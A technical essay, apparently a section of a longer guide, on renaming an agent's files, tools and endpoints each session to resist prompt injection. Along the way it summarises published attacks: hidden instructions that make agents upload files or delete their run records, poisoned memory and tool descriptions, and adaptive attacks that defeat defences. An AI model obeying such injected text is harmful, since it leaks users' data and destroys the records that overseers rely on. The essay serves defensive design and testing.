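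## How to randomise paths, tool names and endpoints for each session

In each session, the harness gives the model a new random name, or *alias*, for each resource and hides the real address from it. The harness records which alias stands for which resource in a private *alias table*.

Randomising paths, tool names and endpoints (the network addresses to which programs send requests) is a form of *moving target defence*. The defender keeps changing the system so that an exploit prepared against one arrangement fails against the next. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019) sorts these defences by what they change, when they change it and how they choose the next arrangement. The protection this gives an agent depends largely on how the harness chooses new names and how often it changes them.

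### The alias table

1. At the start of the session, the harness lists the files, tools and internal endpoints that the agent may use. It draws a random alias for each one, using a generator whose output nobody can predict.
2. It stores the alias table where no tool can read it, for example in its own memory. A table saved inside the sandbox would be one more file for the agent to open.
3. It replaces the real names in everything the model sees at the start. Each tool's *schema*, the structured description of its name, purpose and arguments, now contains an alias. Each folder gets a random *mount point*, the place where it appears in the sandbox's file tree.
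4. When the model makes a call, the harness looks up each alias, checks its permission rules against the real addresses and runs the real tool. If a name is not in the table, it returns an error. It has to reject real names too, because a literal reference would still work if the old name remained valid.
5. The harness replaces real addresses with aliases in folder listings, error messages and other text that the tools themselves generate. It adds new files to the table as they appear.
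6. When the session ends, the harness deletes the table and removes the mount points.

In the salary example, suppose the file-reading tool has the alias `t_5be207c94a1f63d8` and the supplier's report has the alias `f_9c41e07ab25d83f6`. The model finds the report in a folder listing and writes a call containing both aliases. The harness translates them, confirms that the agent may read the report, opens the real file and returns the text.

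If the planted passage in that text names `finance/salaries.xlsx` and the model obeys, the next call contains the reading tool's alias and the path from the passage. The call fails because that path is not in the table, even though the file exists and the agent has permission to read it. If the passage only describes the salary list, the model can find the file's alias and use it, and the harness will translate it like any other.

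The random tool name made no difference to either version, because the model filled it in. A random name hinders an attacker only when the attacker has to write it, as when a program contacts a tool server directly.

### What the harness should translate

The fifth step could easily undo the defence if the harness replaced real addresses wherever they appeared in a tool result. It would find `finance/salaries.xlsx` in the supplier's passage and replace it with the correct alias, giving the model a working address. The contents of files, emails and web pages therefore have to reach the model unchanged.

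Randomising paths also affects legitimate documents, which refer to other files by their real paths. If a project report points to a budget spreadsheet, the agent can't follow the reference directly. The harness can't translate only the legitimate references, because a path looks the same whoever wrote it. It can translate paths in the employee's own request, which arrives separately, though the employee might paste in text from somebody else.

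The harness should also convert aliases back to real addresses when the agent saves a file, sends an email or writes a memory note, because these outlast the session. If the agent's summary links to the supplier's report by its alias, the link will be dead the next day.

If an agent has a command line, the harness cannot reliably find and translate every address in its commands, because a command can build a path out of several pieces or use a pattern that matches many names. The sandbox has to do the renaming instead, so that the agent and the programs it runs all use the same names.

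Mounting a whole folder under a random name doesn't fully protect the files inside it. If the project and finance folders share one randomly named parent, a relative path can reach one from the other without including the parent's name. Separate mount points prevent this, but a search with a wildcard in place of the folder name will still find `salaries.xlsx` if the file keeps its original name. Renaming every file would prevent that too, but it would break any program that expects the old names.

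The translation can also go wrong. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a fault in Cursor, which added a prefix to each tool name to identify its server. When two servers had tools with the same name, Cursor ignored the prefix and ran whichever tool came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other one.

Each entry in the alias table should therefore record the server as well as the tool. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) makes a similar case for MCP, where nothing ties a tool's name, description and input format to a particular provider.

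Tools can also change while an agent is running. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied a protocol that lets websites offer tools to agents. A malicious script on the page removed a legitimate tool and registered its own under the same name. The attack succeeded in every run when the script made the swap before the agent started, and in none when it made the swap after the agent had listed the tools.

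Lee and colleagues recommend binding a tool's identity to its origin. In an alias table, this means each alias should stand for one tool from one source and expire if that tool disappears. A tool that was already malicious when the session began would still get a valid alias.

### Long random names and shuffled names

An alias with 64 random bits has about 18 billion billion possible values and can be written as 16 hexadecimal characters. In a session with 1,000 aliases, the chance that any two match is about one in 37 trillion, and the harness can still check for duplicates.

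Sixty-four bits are useful because an attacker who gets only a limited number of guesses in one session can plant the same passage in many places. With 1,000 guesses in each of a million sessions, the chance of finding a particular kind of file at least once is about 21% with 32 bits and about one in 18 billion with 64 bits.

A simpler scheme shuffles the existing names. Suppose an agent has 11 tools and the harness reassigns their names at random each session. An attacker who writes the email tool's original name then has a 1 in 11 chance, about 9%, of selecting that tool. An exploit that needs two particular tools works 1 time in 110. The nearly 40 million possible arrangements of the names hardly matter to an attacker who needs only one name to be right.

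Shuffling also leaves at least one tool with its own name in about 63% of sessions. A wrong guess runs another real tool, perhaps one that deletes files, whereas an unknown alias would only return an error. And if the planted passage tells the agent to try all 11 names, one of them will be correct.

Unlike random aliases, shuffled names would also give the model false information. For example, a tool described as sending email might be called `read_file`.

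Each alias must be one that the software accepts and the model can copy exactly. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) had to cut tool names to 64 characters and remove most punctuation before commercial services would accept them. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) found that language models often failed to reproduce a file name containing an invisible character.

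*Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (2026) describes a defence that adds a keyed hash, a string that only someone with the secret key can calculate, to each legitimate tool's name. The harness can then recognise a tool that an attacker has added, because its name lacks a valid hash. However, one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, could not copy the hashes exactly.

A harness could generate aliases in the same way, using a new key each session. A hash without a key wouldn't protect the alias, because an attacker who knew the scheme and the file's real name could calculate it.

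### How often to change the names

The harness can choose new names once per installation, once per session, or once per request to the model. A session may contain dozens of requests, because each step of the agent's loop needs one.

| New names for each | A leaked name works until | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Someone reinstalls or resets the agent, perhaps months later | Very little |
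| Session | The session ends | A new table and new schemas at the start |
| Request | The next request | New schemas at every step, and new names throughout the conversation history |

Names chosen at installation stop an exploit written for everyone who uses the same software, but a single leaked transcript exposes that installation until someone changes the names. Generating new names for each session limits the exposure to that session.

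*MetaPI* (2026) includes a defence that puts a random marker around each tool result and tells the model that everything between the markers is data. The harness generates the marker once per run, so text written before the run cannot contain it. Aliases that last for one session have the same protection against text written in advance.

If names change at every request, a leaked name stops working within seconds. This does little to stop an injection that describes its target instead of naming it, because each new request has to show the model the current names. The harness would also need to update every old name in the conversation history, or the model might copy one that no longer works. For most agents, changing names once per session seems the better choice.

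Some personal agents run for weeks without a clear end to the session, so the operator has to decide when to change the names, perhaps after each finished task.

The new names should also be drawn at random, not taken in order from a list. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) considers cloud systems that rotate through a publicly known set of configurations. If the order is fixed, an observer who knows the current position in the cycle can work out which configuration is active.

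### Addresses that have to stay the same

A harness can randomise only the names it translates, so public URLs and the supplier's mailbox stay the same. The harness could give approved websites aliases and refuse every other destination, but the protection would come from the list of approved sites, which would work just as well with their ordinary names.

Many programs look for operating-system files, such as libraries, security certificates or the temporary folder, at paths written into their code. The sandbox has to keep those paths, which are the same on every computer with that operating system. These fixed paths matter less for the salary list than for attacks on the machine itself.

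Like `AGENTS.md`, conventional file names are hard to change because build tools, code editors and version-control systems find their files by name. The harness could show the model an alias for such a file and keep the real name on disk, but this works only if every access goes through the harness. When the agent runs a build command, the build tool uses the real name and may print it in its output.

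Each session can use a different port, but a program can try them all, as the Claude Code flaw showed. Internet standards set aside only 16,384 ports for temporary use, which gives 14 bits of randomness. A program already running on the computer can often get a list of open ports from the operating system.

An authentication token protects a server better than a random port does, because it still works after an attacker has found the port. The harness can send the token separately, so the model never has to see it. Random ports still help avoid accidental conflicts between programs, but they add very little security to a server that already requires a token.

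### Decoy addresses and false alarms

An attacker who uses an expired name reveals that the name has leaked. A harness can detect this with *decoy addresses*, which are false or expired addresses that it keeps only to raise an alarm when something uses them. At the end of a session, it can keep the old aliases as decoys and delete the record of what they stood for.

Raising an alarm at every unknown name would be a mistake, because models miscopy long strings and sometimes guess at files that don't exist. Suppose 0.1% of sessions contain an attack that triggers the alarm, and 2% of clean sessions contain an innocent misnaming. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 would raise real alarms and 1,998 of the other 99,900 would raise false ones, so only about 5% of alarms would be real.

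The harness should raise fewer false alarms if it responds only to names that it once issued or deliberately planted. A model that miscopies a 64-bit alias has practically no chance of writing an expired one by accident. As an illustration, if false alarms fell to 0.01% of clean sessions and the harness still caught the same attacks, about 91% of alarms would be real. In practice this narrower alarm would catch fewer attacks, because it would miss an attacker who guessed a name that the harness had never issued or planted.

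When an agent uses an old alias innocently, the alias would mostly come from memory notes and saved files in which the harness had failed to restore the real names. Original names such as `finance/salaries.xlsx` make worse decoys than expired aliases, because they also appear in legitimate documents.

A decoy can also appear in the agent's tool list. In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) gave agents three fake tools with names and descriptions that would appeal to an attacker. The names were so obviously malicious that no ordinary task should need the tools. Rassul and Rashid also planted fake credentials and checked the arguments of each call against a list of approved values, such as known bank accounts. The fake tools can catch an injection that describes a goal without naming a tool, since the model itself may choose the decoy.

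Rassul and Rashid report that the system detected 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. Most detections came from the list of approved values, which raised 120 alarms over 512 attempts, while the fake tools raised 15. The total of 129 is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, where only 10% of attacks on the same model succeeded without a defence.

Knowing about the fake tools did not always help the attacker. Agents still called them 87 times in attacks written to evade the defence, even though some of those attacks named the fake tools and warned the agent to avoid them.

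Rassul and Rashid saw no false alarms in 485 runs of ordinary tasks. This is encouraging, but 485 runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare enough. Their upper estimate of the rate is 0.79%. At that rate, clean sessions in the example above would produce 789 false alarms, and only 11% of alarms would be real. Reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 clean runs without a false alarm.

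Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky use decoys in the opposite situation, where the agent belongs to an attacker trying to break into a network. Defenders plant fake log entries, passwords and links for the agent to find. In one experiment, the researchers nested 250 folders and gave them names that suggested private documents. The agent followed them to the bottom in all 20 trials.

Decoy files with tempting names are riskier for an organisation's own agent. In the *PrivacyPeek* run, Claude Sonnet 4 opened a password file it did not need, with no attacker involved. If that file had been a decoy, opening it would have raised a false alarm.

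Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also rule out renaming users' files, because users need to recognise them. An alias table avoids this problem, since employees still see the real names and only the agent sees the aliases.

### What renaming costs

A tool's name helps the model decide when to use it. Sneh and colleagues tested this with pairs of tools that were identical except for a "1" or a "2" in the name. Across both orders of presentation, Qwen2.5-7B chose the tool with the "1" an average of 72.6% of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B chose it 65.6%. Both are small models from 2024.

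In the main experiment, each model repeatedly rewrote one tool's name and description, then chose between that tool and four similar ones. DeepSeek's model chose the tool for about 20% of requests before the rewriting and 82% afterwards. Llama 3.1 had the smallest increase, from 20% to 34%.

These experiments measured the choice between tools that could all do the job. They do not show how often a model would pick an unsuitable tool if all the names were random. Random names do prevent a tool's developer from choosing a persuasive name, but a persuasive description remains unless the harness rewrites that too.

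The harness can put ordinary words before the random part, as in `send_email_5be207c94a1f63d8`, so the model can still see what the tool is for. A call to `send_email` alone still fails. Experiments have measured how much accuracy models lose when tools are renamed, but the loss will depend on the model and the quality of the tool descriptions.

Renaming also interferes with *prompt caching*. Model providers can save the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. Tool schemas usually come near the beginning, so one changed name can prevent the provider from reusing anything after it.

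If the instructions and schemas contain 10,000 tokens and a session needs 20 requests, choosing new names once per session lets the model process those tokens once and the provider reuse them for the other 19 requests, whereas changing the names at every request means processing up to 200,000 tokens. The aliases also use more tokens than ordinary names, which adds up in a folder with thousands of files.

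Logs that contain only aliases are of little use once the harness has deleted the alias table. The harness can log the real name beside each alias as it handles the call, and store the log where the agent cannot read it. Requests for human approval should also show real names, because an employee cannot sensibly approve an action identified only as `t_5be207c94a1f63d8`.

Permission rules may stop working if they refer to the old names. JavaScript Obfuscator, a company that sells software for renaming parts of a program, tested a related mistake in *Does obfuscation break AI agent tool permissions?* It renamed the configuration options that held an agent's permission lists but left the tool names alone. The agent framework no longer recognised the options and used its defaults, which allowed everything. The agent then ran a tool that exported customer records and issued a refund without the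 required approval.

The testers had chosen a framework with permissive defaults, so a stricter one might have refused the calls. But the failure produced no error message. When they renamed the fields of the tool call, the framework refused every call, which a developer would notice much sooner. An alias table should translate each call before checking permissions. If it can't find a rule, it should refuse the call so that the developer notices the failure.

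### Existing and proposed systems

No published system appears to rename an agent's files and tools each session to stop prompt injection. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposes a related defence that varies the prompt's structure, so that an attacker cannot predict how the harness separates its instructions from the user's text. The paper reports an average delay of 0.06 milliseconds per request. Looking up aliases would probably be similarly fast, so renaming is unlikely to slow the agent noticeably.

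*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) gives several reasons why moving target defences are uncommon elsewhere. The changes often have to happen within seconds, few people have the compiler or network expertise to build the defences, and security is hard to balance against speed and compatibility. The first two reasons apply less to an agent, because its harness already handles every tool call and can change the names itself. Compatibility is still a serious problem for agents that run ordinary programs.

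*ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that regularly replaces the infrastructure on which AI software runs. It uses Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines and runs them in units called pods. ADA deletes each pod on a timer, or when monitoring detects something unusual, and starts a fresh copy. The new pod has a different network address and none of the old pod's memory. Persistent storage and configuration stay the same unless the operator changes them.

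ADA would do little to protect the salary list. The supplier's report and the spreadsheet would normally be in persistent storage, so both would have the same paths in the new pod. The pod would also have the same tools under the same names. Other programs usually reach a pod through a stable service name, which would still work after the pod's network address changed.

Sheriff and colleagues list prompt injection among the threats that ADA covers and say that the agent's environment changes each session. They do not explain which addresses would change or report any experiment with an attack. They acknowledge that replacing pods may not prevent a very fast theft, and an agent can read and email a file in a few calls.

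They also warn that frequent replacement can destroy evidence. An attacker might get in, lose access when the pod disappears, and get in again before anyone notices the pattern. They suggest keeping an audit record outside the pods. An alias table needs the same kind of record, because after the session ends nobody can tell from the aliases alone which files the agent opened.

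## Why an agent that can read its own context weakens randomisation

The agent needs the current aliases and their meanings in its context to choose a tool or open the right report. An attacker can therefore describe a target without knowing its alias, and the agent can fill in the alias itself.

An agent that can read its own context acts as a *resolver*, something that turns a description into an address. When an employee asks for last month's budget, the agent reads a folder listing, picks out a likely spreadsheet and opens it by its alias. If it obeys a planted request for the salary list, it follows the same steps, and the harness cannot determine from the call whether the description came from the employee or an attacker.

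### Where the agent finds current addresses

An agent can get an alias from the tool descriptions in its context, a folder listing or search, or an earlier tool result.

Tool descriptions are there from the start, because the harness includes them in every request to the model. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, write the agent's choice of action at step t as

a_t ~ π(m_t, {d_κ})

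where π is the model, m_t is the agent's record of the task so far and {d_κ} is the set of all the tools' descriptions. Every description can therefore influence every choice, and the model can always match a request to send email with the right alias.

Attackers can also put their instructions in the tool descriptions, which is called *tool-description poisoning*. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the description of a backup tool contains an instruction to send the user's account details to an outside address before any bank transfer. The agent adds a call to the email tool, which the poisoned text never names, and doesn't call the backup tool.

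They tested such attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. They added instructions to the descriptions of rarely used tools, about 40% of all the tool descriptions, to target frequently used tools such as the one that sends money. Five existing defences reduced the attack success rate but left it fairly high. Few attackers could edit that many descriptions, though, so the result is weak evidence of how often a single bad description would work.

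Random tool names would not stop a poisoned tool description from influencing the model, and a careless harness could make the problem worse. Legitimate descriptions often refer to other tools, for example to require an identity check before a payment. If the harness keeps these references working by replacing real names with aliases in every description, it will also update any tool names in a poisoned one. Shi and colleagues instead separate the descriptions. When a tool call looks unrelated to the user's task, their system moves that tool to a second list and has the model plan with each list separately. They report that this made successful attacks very rare and increased token use by about half.

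The agent usually finds files by listing and searching. A listing shows each alias with the file's size, date and type, and a search returns the aliases of files that contain a given word. Random file names remove one clue, so the agent may have to open more files to find the right one, but it can still use all the others.

The agent does not need to search for an address it has already used in the session. If the employee asked about salaries an hour ago, the alias of the salary list is still in the conversation history. The supplier's passage can include a request for the spreadsheet the agent opened earlier, and the model can copy the alias from the old call. Removing the listing tool at that point would be too late, and a monitor for unusual searches would detect none.

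### How this differs from reading a program's memory

Snow and colleagues' script also found the current addresses inside the victim's system, but it needed a leaked pointer and a bug that let it read the program's memory. An attacker who injects instructions into an agent needs neither, because the agent already lists folders and reads tool descriptions to do its tasks.

The script also handled the addresses it found. In an agent attack, the planted text never contains an alias, and the attacker may not see one even after the theft succeeds.

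The main improvements to memory randomisation either prevent leaks or make leaked addresses expire. An agent has no leak to prevent, because it is given the aliases directly in its context. Execute-only memory has no equivalent for an agent, because a model cannot choose between tools without reading what they do. Faster expiry does not help much, since the agent always has access to the current alias.

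An attacker can rely less on an agent than on a script, because a script runs exactly as written, while a model may ignore the planted text, or follow it and send the wrong file.

### The success rates of literal and descriptive attacks

Suppose that the planted text always reaches the model, that the harness permits the resulting call and that the stolen data gets out. The success rates of the two kinds of attack are then

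P(literal) = r·v

P(descriptive) = r′·s

Here r is the probability that the model obeys an instruction containing an exact address, and v is the probability that the address is valid. For an instruction that describes its target, r′ is the probability that the model obeys, and s is the probability that it then finds the right target. An attacker who knows about the defence will choose whichever works better:

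P(adaptive) = max(r·v, r′·s)

In an invented example, the model follows the literal instruction 30% of the time and the descriptive one 25% of the time, perhaps because the extra searching gives it more chances to detect the injection. When it follows the descriptive instruction, it finds the salary list 90% of the time.

| | Literal attack | Descriptive attack | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
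| Ordinary names | 0.30 × 1 = 30% | 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5% | 30% |
| Random names | 0.30 × 0 ≈ 0% | 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5% | 22.5% |

Randomisation stops practically every copy of the literal exploit, but it reduces the adaptive attacker's success rate by only a quarter. Longer aliases would not reduce it further, because s does not depend on the number of random bits. If the descriptive attack already worked better than the literal one, randomisation would not reduce an adaptive attacker's success rate at all.

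Random names can also lower s. If the agent recognised the salary list mainly by its file name, randomising that name might reduce s from 0.9 to 0.5, and the descriptive attack would then succeed 12.5% of the time. But the agent would have the same difficulty identifying a file that the employee described. The employee can avoid this by giving the real path, which the harness translates, but people often ask for files without knowing exactly where they are.

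Retrying also helps an attacker more if they describe the target than if they guess its alias. Ten guesses at a 64-bit alias have practically no chance of success, but ten independent attempts using a description, each with a 22.5% chance, would succeed at least once 92% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because a description that fails once may well fail again on the same model.

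A literal attack may still succeed after the address fails. A person told that `finance/salaries.xlsx` does not exist would probably look for a similar file, and a helpful agent might do the same, because the path describes the file fairly well. If the agent finds the file this way in a share f of the cases where it obeyed, the literal attack succeeds with probability r·f even though v is 0. With r = 0.30 and f = 0.5, that is 15%. An evaluation should therefore let the agent continue after the first error.

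### Claude Cowork and the largest file

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack in which the attacker did not need to know any file names. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, the security company connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents. The user in the demonstration uploaded a Word document that looked like a skill for analysing such files but also contained instructions in tiny white text on a white background.

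The hidden text contained instructions for the agent to upload the largest available file to Anthropic's file service, using the attacker's account key. When the user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with the new skill, it uploaded a loan estimate that included financial figures and partial social security numbers. Cowork did not ask for approval at any point.

Random names would have made almost no difference, because an ordinary folder listing shows file sizes whatever the files are called. The agent could find the largest file without understanding its contents, so s was probably close to 1. The attacker also did not care which file it was.

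The destination was written out literally, but its address works for everyone. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that blocks most network traffic but allows requests to Anthropic's API. Johann Rehberger had already found this weakness in Claude's chat product. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that the API was the first entry on a short, published list of permitted domains. The attacker's API key then directed the file to the attacker's account.

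PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records after a user gave it a malicious guide to integrating a new tool. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* describes Haiku as Anthropic's weakest model at the time and Opus 4.5 as its most capable. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model, so the demonstrations show that the attack was possible but not how often it works.

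An approval step might have stopped the upload, but users do not always read what they approve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted roughly 93% of permission requests, and that the more requests people see, the less attention they pay to each. Most requests are presumably legitimate, so a high acceptance rate is not a failure in itself.

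### Coding agents that search for a folder

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates for coding agents. Each agent's task was to repair a small to-do application with failing tests. The attacker controlled the application's backend, the server the agent had to contact during testing. When a test failed, the backend returned an error message that presented malicious instructions as the way to fix the problem.

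The experiment tested ten attacks on five models, with the application written in four programming languages and 15 trials of each combination. In a simple research harness, the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). With the Python version of the application, the same attacks succeeded in 61.3% of trials on OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code.

Two of the attacks told the agent to find the folder holding records of its earlier runs, without giving the folder's location. One attack then had the agent delete the records. It succeeded in all 300 trials in the research harness and in every trial on the two commercial products, Codex and Claude Code. The other had the agent loosen the folder's access permissions. It succeeded in 299 of 300 trials in the research harness but in none on the commercial products. Since both attacks began with the same search, the commercial agents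 probably found the folder but refused to change its permissions.

The instructions included the folder's ordinary name, so the search would still have worked if a harness had mounted the parent folder at a random path. Renaming the folder itself would have made a search for the old name fail, and the attacker would have had to describe the folder's contents instead.

Fu and colleagues also reworded three attacks that the commercial products had mostly resisted. One attack originally contained a command with the exact path of a system file that lists user accounts. The reworded version asked the agent to find the file that lists them. The attack success rate rose from 13.3% to 73.3% on Codex, and from 0% to 40% on Claude Code.

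This is the closest available comparison between r·v and r′·s, and the descriptive version worked better even though the real address was still valid. An attacker who knew this would already be using the description, so randomisation would not have reduced their success rate. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the difference on Codex is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 4% to 38% for the original and 48% to 89% for the descriptive version.

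This test doesn't isolate the effect of references, because the rewording also removed an explicit command that the products may have learned to distrust. The other two reworded attacks replaced commands for changing permissions with plain requests, and their success rates rose from 0% to between 33% and 47%. They still named the same folders, so at least some of the improvement had nothing to do with addresses. The account file is also in the same place on every Linux computer, which a model would know from its training, so it is easier to find than a randomly named salary list.

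The high overall success rate depended on where the instructions appeared. In a separate experiment with three of the attacks, Fu and colleagues put the same text in a document, in a log, or in the error message that followed the agent's own action. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the attack in 8.9% of trials when the text was in the document, 35.6% when it was in the log and 93.3% when it was in the error message. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. The supplier's report is most like the document, so the supplier should expect a much lower r′ than the attacker who controlled the backend.

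Another advantage of a live backend over a planted document is that it can respond to what the agent does. Fu and colleagues used one that based each new instruction on the information it had already obtained. Three models each completed a three-stage attack in all 15 runs, ending with the theft of a fake credential. The experiment did not use aliases, but such a backend could request a folder listing and then put a current alias in its next message. A literal attack would then work for the rest of the session, with v back at 1.

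### A second route to the same content

Randomising or blocking one address does little if the agent can reach the same information another way. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, studied agents that had a memory and a searchable collection of documents. Each run had four sessions, and the harness erased the conversation before each new session.

In the first session, the agent read a planted memo containing a supposed compliance rule to forward all outgoing email to an outside auditor. The agent could save this rule to memory. Two sessions of ordinary work followed. In the last session, the user asked for a project status email, and the attack succeeded if the agent sent a copy to the attacker's address.

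One defence removed the tool that recalls saved memories. In the main experiment, which ran each model 40 times, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero for eight of nine openly available models. The ninth sent the email in all 40 runs, but this did not happen again when Leong restarted the system. There is stronger evidence that models hosted on Amazon's Bedrock service got around the defence, as the attack still succeeded in 39 of 40 runs with Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 with gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 40 with GLM-5.

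The agents had searched the documents and found the original memo. Mistral Large 3 never tried to recall the saved note. It read the note's title in a list of memories, which was enough for it to find the rule through document search.

Leong then tested two OpenAI models with different tools removed in the last session. These are the numbers of runs in which the attack succeeded:

| Change in the last session | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.1 |
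|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| No recall tool | 0 of 95 | 74 of 99 |
| No recall tool or list of memories | 17 of 99 | 45 of 100 |
| Recall tool present but returns nothing | 0 of 85 | 0 of 210 |
| No recall tool or document search | 0 of 173 | 0 of 285 |
| No recall tool, list or document search | 0 of 194 | 0 of 253 |

Every successful attack without the recall tool involved a document search in the last session. When Leong removed document search as well, the attack failed in all 905 runs. Removing the tool that lists memories had opposite effects on the two models, so removing a listing tool does not reliably reduce attacks while another route stays open.

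In the row where the recall tool reported no saved value, neither model went on to search the documents. A harness that answers an unknown path with a plain "not found" might therefore stop more literal attacks than one that leaves the agent without a tool it expects. But a memory lookup is rather different from a file path, so this is only a hint that f could be small.

The first row comes from a later set of runs than the other rows, and a software fault had corrupted what the agents saved in the earlier set. The drop from 50 of 50 is therefore only a rough measure of the defence's effect. The document collection also held only three items, which made the memo very easy to find. In a company with a million documents, s would probably be lower.

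The salary figures could likewise exist in a spreadsheet, an old email attachment and a backup. Even if the harness changes the spreadsheet's path, the agent can use a description of the figures to find any of the three copies.

### Where random names still help

Random names still help against attacks that run without the model, such as a script with a hard-coded file path, unless the attacking program can list the current names itself. In the CARI experiments, agents in the research harness installed a package of the attacker's choice in every trial, and code in such a package could search the disk without the model's help.

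Random names also help when the agent cannot list or search. For example, a customer-service agent might be able to open an order only by its reference number, which the customer supplies. If the references are long and random, an injection that asks for another customer's order fails unless the agent guesses a valid reference, so s falls to the chance of doing that. This works only if other customers' references do not appear in earlier results and no other tool can reach the same orders. However, the agent cannot help a customer who has lost the reference.

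A target can be hard to describe even when the agent can search. Suppose an attacker wants one contract among 200 scanned copies that look alike, and can identify it only by its file name from before randomisation. If the agent picks one at random, s is 1/200. With r′ = 0.25, the attack succeeds about once in 800 attempts. This problem doesn't arise if the attacker would accept any of the contracts, and an attacker who wants a particular one can get around it by asking the agent to send all 200.

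## How to test a randomisation defence

The result of a test depends heavily on what its attacker knows, and on whether the planted text names its target or describes it.

### Five attackers

A thorough test runs the same defence against five attackers, all of whom know that the harness renames its resources and how it generates the aliases.

1. Public defaults: the planted text contains the original path or tool name. A low success rate shows that the old names no longer work and that the agent rarely goes looking for the file after the error. It shows nothing about an attacker who rewrites the text.
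2. Expired address: the text contains an alias from an earlier session, perhaps from a leaked transcript. A low rate shows that aliases really do expire, even if the agent has saved some in its memory notes. It doesn't cover an alias that leaks and gets used within the same session.
3. Current address: the testers give the attacker the correct alias for this session. Randomisation can't help here, so the rate should be about the same as with ordinary names. If it is much lower, something else is stopping the attack, such as a permission rule or a model that distrusts random strings.
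4. Description: the text describes the target and leaves the agent to find it. A low rate shows that this model rarely finds and sends the file in this set-up. Randomisation deserves credit only if the rate is higher with ordinary names.
5. Optimisation: the attacker tries many wordings, sees what each one does and improves it. A low rate is the best evidence available, but it holds only for that search method and that number of attempts.

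A developer who tests a defence only against attacks that use public defaults and expired addresses could accurately report an attack success rate near zero, even if an attacker could get around the defence by rewording one passage.

### Static tests and attackers who adapt

A *static* test uses a fixed set of attack texts, often written before the defence existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. None of these defences renamed files or tools, so the results are evidence about testing methods, not about randomisation.

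One of their methods was an automated search. A language model writes a passage, the testers plant it and run the defended agent, and the model then sees the agent's output and a score out of ten before it writes the next version. The search could make up to 800 attempts at each task. The tasks came from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark of simulated office work. These are some of the attack success rates on two models from 2025:

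| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (markers separate trusted from untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (the harness repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (a classifier looks for injections) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
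| MELON (a second run looks for suspicious tool calls) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who used this attack to test a useless defence on that model would have measured a perfect result. The search didn't need many attempts. On tasks where it succeeded without a defence, it took a median of 13 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 on GPT-5 Mini.

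MELON is the most relevant to random names because it relies partly on something the attacker doesn't know. It runs the model again with a hidden request in place of the user's, and flags tool calls that appear in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no information about the defence, and in 95% when it had full details of how the defence worked. That gap is why all five attackers above know how the renaming works.

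People did even better than the search. In a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, whereas the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The gap also appears when different researchers test the same defence. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, on command-line tasks with fixed attack texts. The training reduced the success rate of attacks on the 70B model from 29.6% to 7.8%. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 96% of the time against the same defence. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

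This kind of attacker may be unrealistically strong. People in the competition could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, whereas the supplier learns only whether the salary list arrives. In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) regard prewritten templates as the most practical attack, because real attackers usually have limited computing power and little knowledge of the system.

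However, the supplier could rehearse on a private copy of the same agent and see everything it does. The copy would have different aliases, so the supplier would look for wording that works whatever the aliases are, such as a description instead of a name.

Some defences hold up better against adaptive attacks. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted Nasr and colleagues' attack to test their own defence, which checks whether the agent would still make a tool call if outside text had less influence. On Gemini 2.5, the attack success rate was 0% in static tests and 6.6% in the adaptive test. For other defences that had done well in static tests, the adaptive attack's success rate was between 29.5% and 82.0%. These are the developers' own figures, but they show that an adaptive test can reveal differences between defences that perform similarly in a static one.

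### A controlled experiment

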